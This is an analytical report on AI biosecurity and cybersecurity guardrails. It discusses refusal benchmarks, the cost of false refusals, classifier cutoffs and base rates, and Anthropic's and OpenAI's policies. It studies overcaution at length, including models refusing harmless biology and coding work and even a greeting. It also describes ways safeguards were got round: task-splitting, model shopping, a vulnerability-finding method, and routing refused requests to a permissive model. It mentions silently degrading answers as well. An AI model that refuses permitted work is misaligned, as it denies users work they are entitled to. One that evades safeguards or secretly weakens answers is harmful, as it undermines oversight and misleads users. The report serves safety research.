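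The game is much easier than judging answers to questions about viruses, because the true list is always among the 1,024 candidates and the agent sees at once whether an action caused harm. The experiment illustrates how risk builds up and how much β matters, but a designer can't use it to choose a cutoff for a chatbot.

### BioTIER: two scores for each model

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 language models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. 398 prompts ask for hazardous information that a model should not give the general public. The other 144 are harmless, although many are deliberately close to the boundary. Each model received each prompt ten times, and a jury of three other models judged whether its answers contained what the user asked for.

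The table shows some of the results. Where Marshall and colleagues report only a range for a group of models, the table shows that range.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI), May | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% |
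| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), May | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), May | 45.5% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

The strictest models also refused the largest number of harmless prompts. Compared with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more of the 398 hazardous prompts and 14 to 19 more of the 144 harmless ones. Hazardous prompts make up 73% of the test but a far smaller share of what real users ask. If one biology question in 1,000 were hazardous and the error rates stayed the same, Sonnet 4.6 would stop 15 more hazardous answers per million questions than Opus 4.8 and withhold at least 100,000 more harmless ones, or about 6,700 for each hazardous answer stopped.

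False refusals would probably be less common in real use, because Sonnet 4.6's false refusals clustered near the boundary and ordinary biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless. But a designer can't use the two percentages alone to estimate how many harmless questions a stricter guardrail would refuse. That number also depends on the base rate and on how many real questions are close to the boundary.

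### Moving along the curve or improving it

Engineers compare classifiers by plotting the share of hazards caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly stopped at every cutoff. Changing the cutoff moves the system along this curve. Better estimates raise the curve, so the system catches more hazards for the same number of false refusals. BioTIER records only one point for each model on each date, so it is hard to tell whether a model's cutoff changed or its estimates improved.

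When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2 July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. They take this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. All of the refusals in May were the model's own replies, but almost all of those in July came from a block in the system around the model, which suggests that Google had added a filter or made one stricter.

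A new filter could have raised the curve, but making an existing filter stricter can produce the same test results if the old cutoff was needlessly lax. Suppose a filter gives every harmless prompt a score below 0.2 and spreads the hazardous prompts between 0.2 and 1. Lowering its cutoff from 0.8 to 0.4 would catch many more hazards without adding any false refusals, even though its scores were no better than before. False refusals would start only when the cutoff fell below 0.2.

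GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 moved in the opposite direction. Their refusals of hazardous prompts fell by about 15 and 12 points respectively, while their scores on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Both became less protective with almost no gain in usefulness, at least on these prompts. However, two points is only about three of the 144 harmless prompts. By the rule of three, even a model that answered all 144 might refuse 2% of similar questions in real use.

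SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, now repeats it regularly. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. The model answered about 28 more harmless prompts with almost no loss of protection, but it still withheld answers to 43% of them. Anthropic has said it is working to reduce false positives from its safety classifiers.

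The share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% over roughly the same month. It answered about 34 more hazardous prompts and, at most, a few more harmless ones. SecureBio traced the changes in both models' responses to the blocks around the models. A cutoff that a developer announces at launch may therefore be out of date a few weeks later, even if the model's name stays the same.

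### Strictness and discrimination

A model with a high refusal rate may recognise danger well or may simply refuse a lot. To separate the two, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three prompts. Each set describes the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a borderline pathogen, and one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. Across the 19 models tested in May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

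They then scored the models with the Youden index, which gives zero both to a model that refuses everything and to one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It was stricter and withheld more harmless answers, but it was no better at detecting the dangerous targets on this test.

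The index doesn't account for how much worse one error is than the other, so it can give the wrong guardrail a higher score. On BioTIER, Opus 4.8 scores at least 0.81 and Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.73. But if one question in 1,000 is hazardous, a designer who would accept 10,000 false refusals to stop one hazardous answer should prefer Sonnet 4.6.

### Refusals are not harm

Most people who ask a dangerous question never attack anyone, and many attacks would fail even with the answer, so answering a hazardous prompt in these tests is not necessarily a missed hazard. If one in 10,000 of the hazardous answers that Sonnet 4.6 stops would have contributed to an attack, then at 6,700 false refusals per hazardous answer stopped, it would refuse 67 million harmless prompts to prevent one attack. That could still be worthwhile if the attack would have killed a million people, but probably not if it would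 have harmed one person.

The tests also don't measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. In BioTIER, a wrong answer to a hazardous prompt counts as much as an accurate one if it contains the kind of information requested. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the score as an upper limit on access to information. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often gave partial help with warnings when the target was dangerous, which a simple count of refusals doesn't capture.

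Small changes in the set-up can also affect refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions the models received before each of 36 prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models they tested, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models. A developer who tests a guardrail under one set of instructions can't assume it will behave the same way in another company's product.

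*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test based on longer research tasks, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology behind it. A harmless task could trigger a refusal because it contained flagged keywords, while a hazardous one without them went undetected. Changing the cutoff can't correct this, because the error is in how the system estimates harm. The paper declines to define a single correct pattern of refusals because acceptable risk is "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms".

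### Model shopping

When one model refuses a request, people can ask another. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping", and their results suggest that it takes little effort. They counted a prompt as refused only if the model refused it in at least seven of ten attempts. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts, or 95%. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and using six raised it to 388. Every model refused the remaining ten.

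Someone using only the four leading commercial models retested in July would have got answers to about 60% of the prompts. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, because the other three together answered every prompt that it did.

A guardrail that uses added harm probability would release many of these answers if DeepSeek's were as good as those of the model it guards. But the permissive models are mostly older, smaller or open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), and open-weight models as a group are less capable than the best commercial ones. Since BioTIER doesn't grade the answers, a designer would need to test their quality separately before treating a hazardous answer as already available.

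Open-weight developers are also trying to make their models refuse more. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures come from the company's own tests, which cover many kinds of harm, so they aren't comparable with the BioTIER scores.

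Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of questions that every leading model refuses. They also warn that developers who all follow the same rules may share the same blind spots. Most of the 52 models already share one, since they answered every prompt on a hazardous theme that the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. If the models' estimates of harm for that theme are very low, a slightly lower cutoff won't make them refuse those prompts.

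### Moving a classifier's cutoff

Safety classifiers give each prompt or answer a score between 0 and 1, so researchers can move the cutoff and count missed hazards and false refusals. The score is meant to reflect how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making weapons. A score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance that someone will be harmed, so designers can't compare these cutoffs with the ones derived from fatality limits.

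Many developers use a cutoff of 0.5 by default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two widely used ones had their highest F1 scores at a cutoff of about 0.1. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. It doesn't account for how bad each error is, so 0.1 isn't necessarily the right cutoff for a guardrail. A third model, which had no special training as a classifier, gave similar results at almost any cutoff and tended to flag too much, so changing its cutoff would do little to trade one kind of error for the other.

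A good average score can also hide poor performance at strict settings. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a language model to write out its reasoning before classifying a text as safe or unsafe. They then raised the cutoff to reduce false alarms. These are the averages over nine sets of test data:

| Safe texts wrongly flagged | Unsafe texts caught |
|---|---|
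| 15.3% (default cutoff of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

Without written reasoning, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly three times as many as with it, although its overall accuracy was lower. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the model was wrong, and no cutoff can separate mistakes from correct decisions that have the same extreme scores. In one example from another model, the score for a safe text rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

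Chegini and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, instead of reading it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught no unsafe texts in several data sets. The researchers suggest that the stated numbers were too coarse for fine adjustments. A guardrail with a cutoff of one in a million would need far finer distinctions than a scale of 0 to 100 allows.

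Reasoning does not always make a guardrail better overall. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built a classifier that scores text and images in a single step. It detected harmful answers slightly better than a reasoning classifier (an F1 score of 77.3 against 76.6) and ran about 150 times faster. The reasoning classifier was better at detecting harmful requests (an F1 score of 78.7 against 75.9), largely because of image-only requests. Speed matters when a guardrail checks every answer before the user sees it, and Na's classifier is fast enough to check each sentence as the model writes it.

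### The same cutoff on different questions and models

Developers often set a classifier's cutoff so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, but the rate of false refusals can change later even if the cutoff stays the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), cutoffs that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. A guardrail tuned on one product's users could produce two or three times as many false refusals for another product's users.

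Updating the underlying model can have a larger effect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier. In ten of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, would mean about 141,000 more false refusals a day in a service that receives a million harmless questions daily.

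The update shifted the classifiers' scores, but they still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Shire and Kim could bring the rate of false alarms back to its target by using stored harmless prompts to reset the cutoff. A developer who publishes a cutoff would therefore also need to publish how often it withholds harmless answers, and measure this again after every update.

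These checks need many harmless prompts. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening biological designs, had 362 harmless cases. A cutoff that flags 1% of them depends on about four cases, and the paper calls it "correspondingly unstable". The true rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 0.3% to more than 2%.

### Probabilities for rare events

All these tests treat a prompt as either hazardous or harmless. The Scientist AI guardrail would need a probability of harm for each answer, calibrated for events far rarer than those in ordinary forecasting tests.

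Language models often state overconfident probabilities in their forecasts, according to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were fairly well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance of happening, but that one model was almost certain about events that happened only half the time.

The result for unlikely events is encouraging, but the "less than 10%" range covers both one in 20 and one in a billion. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 real events, 76% of them in sport. Even if a model had given every event a one-in-a-million chance and none had happened, the rule of three would show only that such events happen less often than about once in 460 times.

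Standard scoring methods also barely penalize errors at this scale. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 1,000 and a model puts it at one in a million. The estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, but the model's average Brier score is only about 0.000001 worse than if it had given the true probability. If the event were a harm, a guardrail with a cutoff of one in 100,000 would use that estimate to release an answer 100 times riskier than the cutoff allows.

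An error of a few percentage points can be far larger than the cutoff itself. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their average calibration error was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, which is good for such success rates, but even 1.6 points is 16,000 times a cutoff of one in a million. The panels also gave a plausible range for each estimate, but only 39–80% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the test. A designer who used such ranges to set a safety margin would often make it too small.

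More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast a range of possible case numbers for simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them under control. More capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth too far and set the top of the range too high. The same pattern appeared in historical data on measles and COVID-19, although it reversed for COVID-19 when the models were given the country and starting date.

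The problem did not show up when Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts only on whether a number would exceed a single value. A guardrail with stricter cutoffs for larger disasters has to estimate the death toll as well as the probability of an attack. If a new predictor exaggerates the worst outcomes, the guardrail may withhold more harmless answers, even though the predictor does better on yes-or-no questions.

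Researchers have made more progress on rare events inside the AI system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns the probability that a model produces a particular harmful output, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Like the risk models of attacks, its method breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps, which researchers can estimate from far fewer samples. The paper also proposes a scoring method for probabilities that differ by many factors of ten, to avoid the weakness of the Brier score. A developer could use these tools to estimate how often a model writes a forbidden answer, but not how often a user turns one into an attack.

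## Deployed systems: how rare malicious requests are and what refusals cost

Benchmark builders choose what share of their prompts are hazardous, but in a deployed system that share depends on who uses it. Almost everyone who asks such a system about viruses is a student, a patient, a scientist or someone who has just read the news. When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter refuses more harmless people than malicious ones.

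### Why most refusals are mistaken

Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it stops 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only 0.19% of its refusals are correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives this share directly:

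share of refusals that are correct = bc / (bc + (1−b)f)

Here b is the base rate, c is the share of malicious requests the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it stops. In the table, c is fixed at 95% and f at 0.5%, and only b varies.

| Base rate | Share of refusals that are correct | Harmless requests refused per malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 5 |
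| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 530 |
| 1 in a million | 0.019% | 5,300 |

Catching more malicious requests barely reduces the number of harmless requests refused for each malicious one. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a filter that caught every malicious request would still refuse 500 harmless ones for each. Halving f instead, leaving the catch rate unchanged, would cut the number to about 260. At that catch rate, the filter could wrongly stop only about one harmless request in 105,000 if half of all refusals were to be correct.

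Falsely refusing 530 requests to stop one malicious request may still be worth accepting. If a false refusal wastes ten minutes of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, it costs $10, and 530 of them cost $5,300. At $14.2 million per death, a 1,000-death attack would cost $14.2 billion, so stopping the malicious request is worth at least $5,300 if the answer would have added at least one in 2.7 million to the probability of such an attack. If the request would have led to a $500 fraud, the filter costs more than it saves.

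### Classifier scores and harm probabilities

Developers usually train a safety classifier on examples in which harmful requests are far more common than in real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, and the classifier gives the virus question a score of 0.9. If its scores are calibrated on those examples, requests with this score are nine times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. The score does not account for how rare malicious requests are in real use.

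To include the base rate for a request that scores 0.9, a designer multiplies the odds that a real request is malicious by nine. Odds of about one in 100,000 become about nine in 100,000, or a 0.009% chance that the person asking is malicious. On the log-odds scale, this means adding 2.2 to −11.5, which gives −9.3. The chance of harm is lower still, because most malicious people would fail even with the answer. A guardrail that compared the raw score with a cutoff of one in a million would withhold nearly everything.

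With a system like Scientist AI, a designer could make the opposite mistake of counting the base rate twice. If the system's harm probability is calibrated, it already reflects how few of the people who ask the question mean harm, so multiplying it by the base rate again would make the risk look 100,000 times too small.

A calibrated probability of harm also has to change when the users change. The same question carries a different risk on a hospital's internal system than on a public website, but a classifier may give it the same score on both because the words are identical.

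### How verified identity changes the estimate

In the earlier risk model for the virus question, one asker in 100,000 intended a mass attack, and the answer added one in a trillion to the probability that a million people would die. That was slightly above a cutoff of 0.9 in a trillion, so the AI withheld the answer from the public-health laboratory.

Now suppose the laboratory's staff apply for verified access, and the check accepts 90% of legitimate applicants and 1% of would-be attackers. About one in nine million people who pass intends an attack. The added harm probability falls to about one in 90 trillion, and the guardrail releases the answer. The cutoff is the same, but the result changes because verification provides more information about who is asking.

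But verification can also change other parts of the estimate, so a designer who adjusts only the probability of bad intent will get some cases wrong. A trained virologist who did intend an attack might be 100 times as likely as other attackers to complete the remaining steps, which would bring the estimate back up to about 1.1 in a trillion, just above the cutoff. But an expert is also less likely to need the answer. If the answer were a tenth as likely to make the difference between failure and success, the estimate would fall to about one in nine trillion, and the guardrail would release the answer.

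Verified access also raises the base rate of malicious people among those who don't go through the check. Suppose a million people ask about viruses, and ten of them are malicious. If 900,000 of the harmless ones get verified access, the ten malicious people are among the remaining 100,000, and the base rate in that group is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. If the cutoff stayed the same, the AI would then withhold more answers from students and amateurs who have no institution to vouch for them.

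### Refusal rates on real traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for Anthropic's Claude models, trained on examples that a language model generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, Claude with filters for chemical weapons refused more than 95% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

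These figures are close to the ones in the worked example, but 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations. Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant. The catch rate is also uncertain because it was measured on attacks that researchers assembled, and real attackers may use different methods.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a newer system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The system ran in the background and flagged 0.05% of queries. If one query in 100,000 was malicious and the system caught 95% of those, it flagged about 52 harmless queries for each malicious one, a tenth as many as in the worked example. At the scale of ChatGPT in mid-2025, refusing 0.05% of queries would still mean about 1.3 million refusals a day.

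Part of the improvement comes from checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, which clears more than 99% of what it receives. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing time, but the user still gets an answer.

For three earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifier's cutoff so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They did not derive their cutoffs from a probability of harm. On Anthropic's traffic, those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. With this method, a developer can limit false refusals without knowing the base rate of malicious requests, but it does not choose how much harm to accept, because that depends on what the classifier misses.

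The newest system refused slightly more queries than the best of the earlier ones (0.050% against 0.036%) and cost about an eighth as much to run. Paid testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt, but the counts were so small (one in the new system and five in the old one) that the difference could partly be luck.

A filter's refusal rate puts an upper limit on the share of requests that are malicious. If a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and refuses 0.05% of all requests, no more than about one request in 1,900 can be malicious. The true rate could be thousands of times lower. The limit would be too low if real attackers evade the filter more often than test attackers do, and some seem to adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten.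 The safeguards were less reliable when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had released to the public before. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The same happened with suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and it had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly.

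This figure is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each session contained 20 queries, all equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, roughly five times the December system's rate. Fable's classifiers also covered many more subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence about their accuracy.

An average loss of 5% of sessions could be spread evenly across users or fall entirely on one user in 20. Biologists were closer to the second case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay it by weeks or months. In August, it retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related diversions in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced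 the next version, limits the 85% figure to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the change helped patients and students more than it would help the public-health laboratory.

Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

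Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A guardrail based on added harm probability would probably have released those answers, because withholding them prevented very little harm. One argument for the margin is that a user who gets slightly past the safeguards still reaches only low-risk material. The number of false refusals this protection justifies depends on how often attackers would otherwise get further, which Anthropic doesn't report.

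With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some of the drop came from a rule change, since the new version lets users look for vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them.

### Known misuse is not a base rate

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report also covers biology. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It describes most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and says some had notable dual-use potential.

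The report describes five biology cases in more detail, without claiming that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, a grant application proposed making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted an application for a user in about an hour. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

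Dividing 35 by the number of users does not give a base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the institutions Anthropic searched had a million users between them. If all 35 efforts were malicious and each involved one person, the rate would be about one user in 29,000. If only five had a harmful purpose, it would be one in 200,000, or one in 20,000 if there were also nine undetected cases for each of those five. None of these rates would apply to Claude's ordinary customers, because Anthropic chose to search a group it already considered risky.

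The rate also depends on whether the developer counts people or requests. Anthropic's report describes an app studio in China that used Claude to run fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. One dishonest customer can account for a large share of all malicious requests. The fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange, so a guardrail that checked each answer separately would have had little basis for withholding any of them.

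Reviewers could get a better estimate by drawing accounts at random, including ones that never triggered a classifier, and reading enough of each to judge its purpose. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 300,000 accounts would show that the rate was probably below one in 100,000. Anthropic now keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, though some business customers can avoid this retention.

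Reviewers would still struggle to judge intent, and the person asking may not know the real purpose of the work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use subjects, and that developers also need information about accounts and institutions.

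### What false refusals cost users

Most of the evidence on the harm refusals do is anecdotal. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported in June 2026 that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Fable 5 refused inputs like "Hello". In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist complained that routine tasks had been unpredictably refused for more than a year and was considering cancelling a subscription. People with no complaint seldom write such posts, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how common the problem is.

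In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps to remove human cells from patient samples before genetic testing for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their reports between 60% and 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5's report 75%. The reports took between three and 27 minutes, and the whole comparison cost $4.59.

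This was one question, but Opus 5.5 also refused many of the harmless prompts in BioTIER. The experiment suggests that once these researchers knew which other model to try, they could have worked around the refusal in minutes for a few cents. When good substitutes exist, false refusals do less damage and correct refusals prevent less harm. Both effects are largest where the guarded model is much better than anything else available.

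Programmers have made similar reports. The blog Rentier Digital described a test that the benchmark project BridgeMind ran after Fable 5 returned in July. Nine of 12 debugging tasks were diverted to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind scored the diverted tasks as zero, so the fall overstates the loss to an ordinary user, who would have received the weaker model's answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw diversions about 8% of the time on a broader set of tasks.

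None of these accounts measures how much research or defensive security work was lost to refusals. A developer could measure this by releasing a random sample of the low-risk answers its classifier had flagged, then comparing the progress of users who received them with that of users who were refused. The time and money lost by refused users would provide a measured value for B, the loss from a false refusal, to replace the $10 assumed here. Such a trial would be too dangerous for requests with a substantial chance of causing a disaster, but most requests in the safety margin are ones the developer already believes are harmless.

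### Alternatives to refusal

A false alarm does less damage if the guardrail gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. Suppose Fable's answer is worth $10 to a harmless user and Opus's is worth $8. Diverting the request to Opus costs the user $2, while refusing it costs $10, so the cutoff for diversion should be one-fifth of the cutoff for refusal. But Opus may also help an attacker. If it gives half as much dangerous help as Fable, diversion prevents only half the harm, and its cutoff should be two-fifths of the cutoff for refusal.

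One of Anthropic's cases suggests that diversion can work. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the chikungunya case, by contrast, the operators of the platform the researchers used built their own diversion system, which used a more permissive model from another company for requests that Claude would refuse.

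How much a diversion affects users also depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically took over flagged requests. Software that connected to Fable 5 directly received a refusal instead, unless its developer had turned on the fallback. A false alarm could therefore give someone using Anthropic's apps a slightly worse answer, but leave someone using other software with no answer.

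The AI could also give a partial answer. For the virus question, it could explain in general how viruses adapt to new hosts, without naming the changes that make one strain spread faster. A student might lose almost nothing, but the public-health laboratory needs those details to decide which outbreaks to watch. An attacker could also try to assemble the missing details from several partial answers.

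Some partial answers are accidental. The 2025 classifiers score an answer as the model writes it and stop it when the score passes the cutoff, by which time the user may have read the beginning. During one test, a fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the text. Checking the whole answer before showing any of it would prevent this, but every user would wait longer.

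The least visible option is to make the answer worse without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's plan at launch to do this for requests about developing advanced language models. A harmless user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. One who receives a weakened answer may rely on it, so this kind of false alarm can do more harm than a refusal. These false alarms are also harder to count, because the people affected don't know to complain.

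Verified access lets people who pass a check get the full answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts 149 of the test's 398 hazardous prompts in a category that models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. Refusing one of those prompts is a mistake only when the person asking is a verified researcher.

By 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. Information security matters because an attacker who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. Anthropic later set up separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Members of the life sciences programme can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research.

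These programmes replace repeated false refusals with a single application, which is worthwhile for a large laboratory that asks thousands of questions but not for a student with only one. Someone who is wrongly rejected may be refused every answer in the subject. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected US organisations, so a public-health laboratory in another country would still have had its virus question sent to a weaker model.

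## Law and company policy: who sets the cutoff and whether it is public

In every deployed system described so far, the developer decided how strict its filters would be. Governments have begun to require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The laws and the companies' own policies mostly name model abilities that call for extra safeguards, and none of them states an acceptable probability of harm.

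### What the companies commit to

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists several such abilities. One is giving significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models that can do this, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so one reader could take it to mean 1% more likely and another twice as likely. For a rare event, these readings correspond to log-odds limits of 0.01 and 0.69.

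Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company at first promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

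Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The cost formula makes the same comparison, but Anthropic doesn't have to say how many lost answers it would accept to prevent one death. The policy also sets no cutoff for individual answers. Its closest equivalent is a promise that the filters against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic could keep that promise by refusing far more harmless questions.

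OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this phrase too vague because it is compatible with any level of danger. OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient, and a board committee oversees the decision.

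OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has taken a stricter line in public. He told the UN Security Council in September that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He was speaking mainly about keeping AI under human control, but applied to single answers, his standard would mean a cutoff of zero. OpenAI's models do answer questions about biology, so the company must in practice accept some risk, and this public position will make it hard to publish the level it accepts.

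Unlike a harm-probability cutoff, OpenAI's thresholds depend only on what a model can do. A model's rating would be the same whether one user in 100 or one in a million was a criminal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September and set out the stronger safeguards it required.

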